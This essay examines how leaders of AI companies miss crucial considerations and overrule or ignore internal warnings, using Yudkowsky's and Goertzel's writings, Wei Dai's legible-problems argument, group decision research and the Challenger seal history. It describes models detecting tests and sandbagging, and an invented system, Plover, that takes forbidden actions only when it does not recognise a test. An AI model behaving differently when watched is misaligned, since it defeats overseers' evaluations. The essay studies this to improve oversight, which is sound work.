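# How leaders of high-stakes AI projects miss crucial considerations and ignore dissenting scientists

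## What it means to miss a crucial consideration or to ignore a warning

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies are trying to build AI systems that can do most of the intellectual work people now do. Some of their leaders also discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The companies treat this work as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling its most capable models, covers only "severe harm", by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there is now a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that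 the industry is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

Engineers can repair many of the faults that arise in a high-stakes AI project, but not a decision to go ahead with a mistaken plan. Leaders miss a crucial consideration when they overlook something that should have changed the whole plan, and they ignore a warning when their own scientists raise a concern and they do not act on it. Both failures matter more if the danger depends on what developers choose to do, as Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the odds of disaster are not fixed and depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

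### Who leads, and what only leaders can decide

The leaders of an AI project are the founders, chief executives, senior research heads and board members who can stop, delay or redirect it. They decide whether to train a model, how thoroughly to test it, whether to release it, when to pause, and what to publish about its dangers. A scientist who designs a better test still needs a leader to keep the model off the market because of the result.

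Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose others. The chief executive or a designee then makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. OpenAI is now revising these rules. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had found the framework no longer suited to the systems it was building.

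Anthropic's leaders have similar latitude. The company describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework, and its notes on the revisions (Anthropic, 2026) state explicitly that the company remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

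Leaders used these powers several times in 2026. In August OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it cited a security incident at the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, not only before release. In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* put it. On November 30 Amodei announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's latest model and, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier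 model to address security* (2026), left open a longer delay if the company was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described this as a delay to training, which is a stronger step than a delay to release.

Governments can also try to influence these decisions. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with each customer approved individually. For most of the choices described below, however, the people who could have said no worked for the company or sat on its board.

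### Crucial considerations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the term "crucial consideration" in a lecture at Oxford in July 2014. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a walker in a forest with a map, a compass and a heavy supply of water. The walker works out the exact bearing and how much water to pour away without running short. These are ordinary considerations, and each improves the journey a little. Then the walker notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere. The work on the bearing is now worthless because it depended on the needle.

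A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn a plan, not merely adjust it, if someone took it into account. Bostrom also defines the term more exactly. Suppose a person judges outcomes by a fixed standard and has chosen a large intermediate goal as the way to do well by it. A crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of reaching that goal, meaning the value of the possible results weighted by their likelihood.

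A crucial consideration need not be a reason to stop. Bostrom describes "deliberation ladders", in which one crucial consideration after another reverses the conclusion. In his example, nanotechnology promises better medicine and cleaner energy, so we should fund it. But it could also yield new weapons of mass destruction, so we should not. Somebody will develop it sooner or later, though, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it, so we should fund it. Yet the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare. But nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, so perhaps it should start at once. Bostrom continues for several more steps and sees no reason to think the last one is final. He says the same template could fit other technologies with both benefits and dangers.

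Bostrom suggests that one reason some plans are so exposed to reversals is that nobody has experience steering the far future, whereas billions of people have tried to live ordinary good lives and learned from the results. Nobody has experience with superintelligence either, because it has not been built yet. Bostrom tentatively advises people in this position to avoid hasty acts that cannot be undone and to look for the considerations they are still missing. He adds that we should usually respond to a startling new argument less strongly than seems warranted, since another may soon follow it. A leader could fairly cite that last point against a scientist who has just found a reason to halt everything.

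### Friendly AI and alignment

Friendly AI is the older name for AI built to have goals that are good for people. This work is now mostly called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, including when nobody can check. The two ideas are close but not identical, because makers can intend something bad. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its framework. A model with "value alignment" applies human values in new situations without instructions, while a model with "instruction alignment" reliably follows its instructions, even vague ones, so safety depends on the instructions ruling out serious harm.

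To see why the absence of this subject from a plan would be a crucial consideration, take a much simplified project. The finished system has good goals with probability *p*. If its goals are good the world gains *G*, and if they are not the world loses *L*. The expected value of building it is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the project is worth starting only when *p* exceeds 0.9. Suppose the team then makes the system twice as powerful, and both *G* and *L* double. The threshold stays at 0.9. More capability cannot make up for doubtful goals; it only raises the stakes. A plan that never mentions the system's goals has in effect set *p* at 1, and all its careful work on speed, cost and accuracy rests on that figure, much as the walker's bearing rested on the compass.

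The formula compares building the system with nobody building it. A leader who expects a rival to build one anyway is instead comparing the chance that the project's system will have good goals with the chance that the rival's will.

It is also hard to find out what *p* is. Anthropic cautions in its policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, and that analysts of more capable models should consider whether this makes much of their key evidence suspect. OpenAI has a category called "sandbagging" for models that perform differently in a safety test than under real conditions. A good test result can therefore mean that a model is safe, or only that it behaves safely when it identifies its situation as a test.

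People who accept all this can still disagree about the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped popularize the term Friendly AI, concluded in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that a builder should not proceed without positive knowledge that it is safe to do so. A commenter on the essay, whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg (later a co-founder of DeepMind), objected that anyone who tries to solve friendliness without a concrete design will probably miss important things. He also expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited for a solution would be unlikely to finish first. He had weighed the consideration and drawn a different conclusion, possibly a wrong one, rather than missed it.

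### One project, two failures

An invented project will help distinguish the two failures. A company is training a system called Plover to plan and run experiments in its customers' laboratories. The launch date is March 1. Before then, Plover must complete 600 test tasks, at least 95 per cent of them without taking a forbidden action. It completes 97 per cent without taking one.

In the first version of the story, the leaders miss a crucial consideration. They spend the winter on sensible work, arguing about the price, fixing a fault that makes Plover slow, and dropping a feature that confuses customers. Nobody asks whether the company can check what Plover's goals are, or whether its behavior in tests predicts its behavior after launch. Plover launches on March 1. The leaders have broken no rule and silenced no one, and they might well have waited if somebody had raised these questions.

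In the second version, a scientist on the testing team does raise it. Three weeks before the launch, she writes to the head of research and copies the chief executive. She reports that in 40 of the 600 tasks, Plover's working notes include a remark that the task looks like a test, and that all its forbidden actions came in the other 560. The score may therefore make Plover look safer than it is. She asks the company to hold the launch until it has a check that works whether or not Plover notices it. The head of research thanks her and puts the matter on the list for the next version, and Plover launches on March 1.

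An internal warning is a statement by someone inside a project, made to someone above them, that a plan or system is dangerous. Dissent is open disagreement by a member of the project with a decision taken or about to be taken. A researcher who writes a letter to her director saying that a system is dangerous gives an internal warning. If she then tells a staff meeting that the company is wrong to keep the launch date, she is dissenting. The two often occur together, but an engineer can report a danger and then accept the decision, and a researcher can dissent from a launch for reasons unrelated to danger.

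The remedies differ as well. A better channel for complaints would not help in the first version, because nobody has a complaint to send. In the second, a search for overlooked ideas would only turn up the idea that someone has already sent to the head of research.

If the head of research had spent a week on the letter, asked other staff to repeat the analysis, found that the 40 tasks were simply the easiest ones, and kept the date, he or she would have overruled the warning, not ignored it. An outsider who sees only the launch date cannot tell which happened without knowing what took place between the letter and the launch. The outcome does not show which happened either. Plover may turn out to be harmless, but the head of research who filed the letter without examining it had no grounds for expecting that.

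### A warning heard but not understood

A single decision can contain both failures. In a third version, the chief executive takes the letter seriously but reads it as a complaint that 600 tasks are too few. She orders 400 more and delays the launch by ten days. Plover passes again. Yet if Plover can recognise tests, 1,000 tasks may reveal little more than 600 did about how it behaves elsewhere. She has acted on the warning, but by adjusting her plan when she needed a different one, because it has not occurred to her that a system might behave well *because* somebody is testing it.

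In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), the researcher Wei Dai calls problems of this kind illegible, meaning that they are obscure to company leaders and policymakers or fall in a common blind spot. Legible problems are those that leaders and policymakers can readily understand. He argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem is visibly unsolved, but may well release one with an illegible problem still open. If so, making an illegible problem understandable would be almost as valuable as solving it. On this view, part of the task in the Plover case falls to the scientist, who has to convey the idea as well as the finding.

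Wei Dai offers this as an argument, not as a finding from cases, and several readers doubted its first half. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Nobody needed specialist knowledge to see that something had gone wrong. Another reader argued that some incentives can make people remarkably bad at noticing problems that are easy to understand. If so, a clearer letter might not have moved Plover's launch.

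### Four explanations

Writers on AI and on older disasters have given four main explanations of why leaders go ahead in cases like these. The first is that people committed to a goal fail to notice the idea that would undo it, as Yudkowsky later said of his own early plans. The second is that a warning sign which has done no harm so far comes to look normal within an organisation, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance. The third is that leaders know the danger but go on because they expect less careful rivals to set the pace if they stop. Anthropic says this is why it does not commit alone to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. The fourth is that leaders are often right to overrule dissent, because warnings are common, many are mistaken, and a project that stopped for every one would never finish.

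## The view that leaders do not see what matters

On this view, the people who run an AI project work hard on their plan and are neither reckless nor dishonest, but they either never think of the idea that would overturn it or don't see how much it matters. A leader who fully grasped the idea would change course. This view is fairly hopeful because the remedy is to find the missing idea and explain it well.

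### Yudkowsky's account of his own plans

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is Yudkowsky's unusually frank account of his own failure of this kind. In 1997 he drew up proposals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He meant to build it at full speed, without regard to whether its goals would be good for people. By 2001 he had noticed this problem, known as Friendly AI, but he did not stop. In late 2002 he saw that the 1997 proposals would have been fatal, to the extent that they were coherent enough to do anything, and concluded that he had spent six years taking care to avoid changing his mind.

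Yudkowsky's thinking in 2001 does not fit well with a simple version of the view. He already had the crucial consideration by then, but it changed little because he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". He compares himself to a teenager who does not wear a seat belt, and who would never claim to be indestructible but does not quite believe that a crash is allowed to happen. Yudkowsky always wore his own seat belt, but he thought the future was indestructible. He thought that if humanity survived long enough to create a superintelligence, the superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong.

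Yudkowsky also writes that stopping would have meant losing status. Lay audiences and fellow AGI researchers wanted to see code, or at least someone ready to write it as soon as the money came, and anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once. People in the field understood researchers who claimed to know how to build AGI, and those who worked on narrower systems because they did not know how. They did not know what to make of someone who intended to build AGI, could not yet do it, and was trying to find out what was missing. Yudkowsky had absorbed this attitude himself, so he would have felt the loss even if nobody else had noticed.

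Rivals were another influence. An AGI researcher can easily picture a headline announcing that somebody else built AGI first, and a founder knows that venture capital can run out. Yudkowsky suspected that killing six billion people by mistake was less real to them. When someone raised Friendly AI, they would reply that a project that delayed for safety would lose to projects that did not care about it. Yudkowsky used to say the same thing. The reply may be correct, but he thought it came so readily because the speaker feared the rival and not his own error.

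Ignorance made this worse. Before 2002, Yudkowsky made careful arguments for accepting the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He later concluded that he could make them only because he did not understand the problem, since a person who does not know the rules cannot estimate the penalty for breaking them. A builder in that position has no sound way to estimate *p*, the chance that the AI's goals are good, and may set it high because no one has proved there is danger.

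This account is Yudkowsky's own recollection, written six years later in an essay urging other researchers to see the same mistake in themselves. He points out that he had no code ready to run, so nobody can check what his plan would have done. He also concedes that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. One reader asked how much such large past failures had lowered his confidence in his current ideas. The question was reasonable, because he had been badly wrong for years and was now certain again. Still, the account has some weight because it goes against his own interest, and because it shows that a person can acknowledge a crucial consideration and go on as before.

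### A builder who knew the argument

Ben Goertzel, who was building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, is a harder case for this view. The Singularity Institute for AI, the research group Yudkowsky belonged to, had helped fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel for a time held the title of director of research at the institute. In October 2010, readers influenced by the institute told him they hoped his project would fail so that he would not kill everybody. He answered them in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

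Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for it in print, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read. In his version, most possible minds would care nothing for human beings. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them. Once an AGI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself very quickly, which people around the institute called a "hard takeoff", and people could do little to stop it. Unless its original design was provably friendly, the resulting AGI would probably not respect our right to exist.

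Goertzel agreed that this reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the point about possible minds fairly plausible, but he thought human values were robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. He thought the odds of different outcomes from a takeoff depended on features of the system that researchers would discover only by experimenting with early versions.

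He also doubted that anyone could deliver the proof the institute wanted. Nobody knows how to turn the everyday notion of safety into an exact mathematical goal. He suspected that any intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design that came closer to being provably safe, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

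He proposed instead building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch for dangers. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people using early systems than about a hard takeoff. He added that delay would also harm people, because advanced AGI could help cure diseases.

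Goertzel may have been wrong, but he had not missed the consideration. Five years later he returned to it at length in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel 2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name. Yudkowsky could answer that the catastrophe was never real to Goertzel, but he could say that of anyone who disagreed, so the disagreement itself cannot be the evidence. It would be stronger evidence if a leader could not name any finding that would make him stop. Goertzel at least listed a pause among the possible results of his experiments. But his plan rests on a large assumption, that the serious dangers will appear in the early systems.

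### Problems that do not hold anyone back

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) assumes that leaders will delay releasing an AI system only because of problems they understand. If so, research on one of those problems reduces the danger but also removes a reason to wait, so leaders release the system sooner. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems, which leaders don't understand. Researchers and their funders are likely to neglect these problems anyway, because what is obscure to leaders is often obscure to them too.

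Suppose, for example, that researchers need six years to solve the problems leaders can see, and eight years to solve one that leaders cannot see. The leaders release the system in year six, two years before it is safe. If a hiring drive cuts the six years to four, they release it in year four, and people use it for four years before anyone solves the hidden problem. If someone instead makes the leaders understand the hidden problem in year three, they wait until year eight to release the system.

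Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little to reduce the risk of a final catastrophe, and may even increase it. Research can go from helpful to harmful once its subject becomes widely understood, if other problems are still hidden. He traces the idea to his unease on hearing that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said that he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised that he really wanted them to work on the neglected problems.

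The essay gave no examples, and readers asked for some. Wei Dai explained that if he named a problem that most people cannot see, most would dismiss it as unreal, and the argument would get lost. He soon published a list anyway, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), with about 25 entries. One is that even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants might give that person control over future space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and this power could corrupt the person's values or reveal that they were dismaying from the start.

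Another consideration is that AI may manipulate people, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief notes, Dai argues that defending against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. He thinks this could take several decades, judging by comparable fields.

The list also includes the philosophical competence of AI. Companies that rely on AI to help with safety research need it to reason well about questions that have no known answers to check against, and Wei Dai fears catastrophic philosophical mistakes if it cannot. In an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

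A pass rate on 600 laboratory tasks, like the one that reassured Plover's makers, would not settle any of these questions. One reader of the original essay suggested that a problem may be hard to see because it affects only future systems, takes a long chain of reasoning to understand, or contradicts an assumption that people make about existing systems. Goertzel's programme of experiments could easily miss a problem that appears only in later systems. The reader also suggested that a problem may be emotionally or politically inconvenient, but this fits the view less well, because a leader may understand an inconvenient problem perfectly.

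A problem is not necessarily important because it is obscure, either. Another reader suspected that people had neglected many such problems for good reason, and worried that the argument would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. Wei Dai anticipated an objection, which he associates with Christiano, that work on today's visible problems may teach researchers what they need for the obscure ones, in which case they cannot skip it. He replied that one should also ask whether some even less visible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

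### Would leaders stop for a problem they can see?

This argument depends on what one reader called "the halt assumption", that leaders will want to stop if they can see an unsolved problem. If it is false, the invented figures lead to a different result. Suppose the market fixes the release in year five whatever the researchers say. Solving the visible problems by year four then makes the system safer without shortening the time before release. Explaining the hidden problem, however well, does not delay the release.

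Several readers of Wei Dai's essay thought this closer to the truth. One expected that competition would push leaders to release a system even if they clearly understood that it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Another pointed to habits that the software industry formed long before modern AI. Once companies could update programs on their own servers, they began to release them early, let users find the faults, and then fix them. A third reader discussed Carlsmith, assuming that he would work on Anthropic's model spec, the document describing how its models should behave. This reader thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because the spec was poor, and argued that without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec.

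Wei Dai replied that if leaders ignore some problems they understand, one can replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment" and apply the argument to the problems that fit that description. He gave examples of what he thought would hold back a release: probably "wokeness" at xAI, and at most companies a model that expressed a wish to exterminate humanity or helped terrorists on request.

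The reply preserves the logic of Wei Dai's advice but limits it to research on problems that actually delay releases, and somebody has to find out which problems those are. It also weakens the case for explaining obscure problems to leaders, since they can come to understand a problem and still not delay a release because of it.

Leaders do sometimes stop for a visible problem, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but those pauses lasted only weeks. The leaders may have resumed work as soon as the visible problem looked solved, or they may have believed that they could not stop for longer. Either would explain the short pauses, so their length does not show which account is right.

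According to one reader, some safety researchers object that obscure problems will become obvious by themselves as AI grows more capable, so it is better to have solutions ready than to spend years persuading people. Another reader added that the best time to work on a danger may be just before systems become capable of it, when researchers can reproduce it and test remedies. Both points depend on the evidence arriving while there is still time to use it. Wei Dai doubts that it will for AI persuasion, the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. He thinks at least one of these problems will probably remain unsolved without a long pause, perhaps of several decades.

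He was surprised that nobody had written down such a simple argument by 2025, after decades of discussion. A reader replied that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had given its core logic in a 2023 talk, in different terms. If so, the idea had been public for two years and a specialist in the subject had not come across it.

### What one member of a group knows

A group can also make a decision without using what some of its members know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which the members together have enough information to make the best choice, but each member's own share makes a worse one look better.

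*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a small example that applies easily to Plover. Three managers must decide whether to launch. There are four reasons to launch and seven to wait, all equally good. Every manager knows all four reasons to launch and the same one reason to wait. Each also knows two reasons to wait that the others don't. Each therefore knows four reasons to launch and three to wait, and favours launching. If they shared everything they knew, they would see that the reasons to wait outnumber the reasons to launch, and would change their minds.

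Discussion might be expected to correct the error, but Stasser and Titus predicted that it often would not. The more people know a fact, the more likely it is that at least one of them will mention it. If each person who knows a fact brings it up with probability *q*, independently of the others, then a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each manager has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any reason they know (*q* = 0.3), a reason that all three know has about a 66 per cent chance of coming up, and a reason that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. On average the managers mention 2.6 different reasons to launch and 2.5 to wait, although there are four reasons to launch and seven to wait.

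People also tend to recall and argue for what supports the option they already prefer. Suppose the three managers mention a reason to launch with probability 0.4 and a reason to wait with probability 0.2. They then hear, on average, 3.1 reasons to launch and 1.7 to wait. All three may leave the meeting more confident than they came, even though nobody lied or kept a secret.

Stasser and Titus tested their prediction on 228 students at Miami University, who met in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate's full profile contained 16 items. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups every member read all three full profiles. In the others each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and no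 two members read the same good point. Together the four members still had A's complete profile. The experimenters told everyone that the other members might have different information.

When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose A, but only 18 per cent (seven of 38) did so when the experimenters had divided the information among members. The bias grew during discussion. In the groups whose members had all received material favouring B, the share of individuals who preferred B rose from 61 per cent before the discussion to 75 per cent afterwards. Members also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, even though most members had already read those points.

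Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the merits of A, so in some groups they gave two members material favouring B and two members material favouring C. Those groups instead chose A slightly less often, though the difference could have been chance. All seven groups that chose A, the best candidate, despite the divided information happened to include at least two members who preferred A from the start.

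Later studies mostly agree. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a more recent study of group decisions, reports that Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled the results of 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. Bigger meetings do not necessarily help, because according to the same paper, larger groups typically talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on what everybody already knows. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes mention another problem, which is that people cannot remember everything they have read.

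People who vote without first sharing what they know can reach a conclusion that their combined evidence does not support. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people judging a suspect. All of them know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows a different piece that points to innocence. All three would vote guilty, although together they hold three pieces of evidence for innocence and two for guilt.

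The experiments only partly resemble decisions at an AI company. Students choosing an imaginary president have equal rank and nothing at stake, and each piece of information matters roughly equally. A scientist at an AI company may know one fact that outweighs all the rest. Such a fact could be easier to get across if it is as striking as a break-in at another company, or much harder if only a specialist can see why it matters. The scientist may also not be in the meeting where the leaders decide. Still, the experiments show that intelligent people acting in good faith can discuss a question and miss what one of them knows.

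### Muehlhauser's question

How much leaders see in time also depends on how AI develops. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), asked whether the world's elites would "navigate the creation of AI just fine". He answered "probably not" in *Elites and AI*, a collection of other people's opinions on the question.

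Muehlhauser first argued for hope, crediting the basic structure of the argument to Carl Shulman. AI will probably show visible signs of danger before it becomes dangerous, he argued, because performance in areas such as vision, speech and games has mostly improved smoothly. Leaders act on visible threats, as they did on asteroids. They also have a more personal interest in avoiding an AI disaster than in limiting climate change, and they can find good expert advice in simple ways, such as asking Nobel laureates.

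Muehlhauser remained worried. He thought that otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety, and that many who had believed AI was near had not taken its dangers seriously. He also thought that elites had handled climate change, the 2008 financial crisis and other problems badly despite plenty of warning. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 per cent, and he expected safety measures to be insufficient even if the signals came.

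*Elites and AI* describes the opinions it collects as a convenience sample, but they show where people disagreed. Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was optimistic, partly because he expected people to check for risks more thoroughly than in the past. For example, he thought physicists on the Manhattan Project had dismissed, without much double-checking, the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Readers disputed this. One cited a careful technical report on the question, and another pointed out that the report dates from August 1946, after the first bombs had exploded, though it presumably built on earlier calculations. Anna Salamon of MIRI observed that nobody would benefit if AI killed everyone, which gives rivals a reason to solve the problem together. Wei Dai expected elites to scramble at the last minute to slow AI down and find ways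 to control it, probably too late.

Christiano was among the optimists, though he also wrote about what could go wrong. In the scenario he thought most likely, people would see, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete with humans in every area was coming. Researchers and governments would grow more concerned about safety, and developers would meet each difficult control problem only after practising on slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes. Much of the first part has happened, in that the signs are visible and governments and researchers discuss the danger openly. Yet his statement on joining OpenAI's board in 2026 was much less hopeful.

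## The view that organisations come to treat danger signs as routine

In Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance, a group can come to treat danger signs as routine without anyone being ignorant or reckless. The group finds something its design did not allow for, studies it, and decides it is acceptable. The next time, the group compares what it finds with the previous case instead of the original design, and accepts a little more.

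Suppose Plover's makers launch it despite the 40 remarks about tests, and no customer is harmed. When the next version produces 60 such remarks, the testing team may report that the figure is in line with experience. The makers then no longer treat the remarks as a reason to wait, even though nobody has shown that they are harmless.

### The seals before Challenger

Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986. All seven people aboard died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a failed joint in the right booster rocket. A contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the work. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup, and putty to keep hot gas away from them. Neither organisation expected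 the gas to reach the O-rings.

In a 1977 pressure test, before any shuttle had flown, the joint opened slightly where Thiokol had predicted it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed, and one warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the third flight. A year later, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the second ring might not seal if the first one failed, so a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that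 the second ring would work in all but rare cases.

After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so the margin was about 5 per cent. Marshall concluded in its problem report that the damage was "not a constraint to future launches". In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its seals at 53°F, the coldest so far, and gas blew past the first ring in several joints, leaving jet-black grease behind the ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, but judged the condition acceptable. By the time of the headquarters review, Thiokol's 18-page analysis had been reduced to a single chart that left out temperature.

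On a flight that April, the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas then damaged the second ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which is a formal bar on flying until somebody resolves the problem or justifies going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row, because he thought that a weak leak test had let a faulty seal through and that testing at higher pressure would catch the next one. But high-pressure tests blew holes in the putty, and gas reached the rings through those holes. As NASA raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage to them rose from 12 per cent to 56 and then 88. Witnesses from both organisations said they had known that the test could contribute to the damage.

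Some engineers no longer accepted this. On July 31, 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, that if the same failure occurred in a joint between booster segments, the joint might or might not hold, and people could die. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members soon complained of obstruction, and one of their memos began "HELP!" In December a Thiokol manager, Brian Russell, asked for the problem to be marked as closed, although nobody had solved it. He told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to do it."

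### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah raised their concerns with NASA officials in Alabama and Florida by teleconference. They argued that cold rubber is stiff and might seal too slowly. Boisjoly compared it to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. According to testimony to the Commission, Lund recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with.

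NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data they had. When somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, as he had seen when he inspected the recovered parts. Mulloy cited tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than a real joint. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. By his own account, Mulloy objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones.

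Thiokol's team asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch, and gave up when they saw that they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. When the teleconference resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

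Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that the boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the switch until days afterwards. The evidence was too inconclusive to prove the launch either safe or unsafe, so the switch was enough to turn a delay into a launch, even though nobody had changed their mind about the seals. The engineers could not have met the new standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on Challenger, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

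However, they could have made a better case. The managers looked only at flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about once in 300 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the Commission drew the line between warm and cold after the accident. It also covers only the joints between booster segments. The nozzle joints had been damaged on many warm flights, so counting all the joints together would have shown a much weaker pattern. Still, nobody at Thiokol or NASA had done the analysis, so part of the failure fits the previous explanation, that people did not see what mattered.

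### Drift or a knowing gamble?

Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". She changed her mind in the National Archives, where she found that the Commission had misunderstood NASA's technical language and that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. After each flight the engineers looked for what had gone wrong and fixed it, and because the shuttle kept coming back, the fixes seemed to work.

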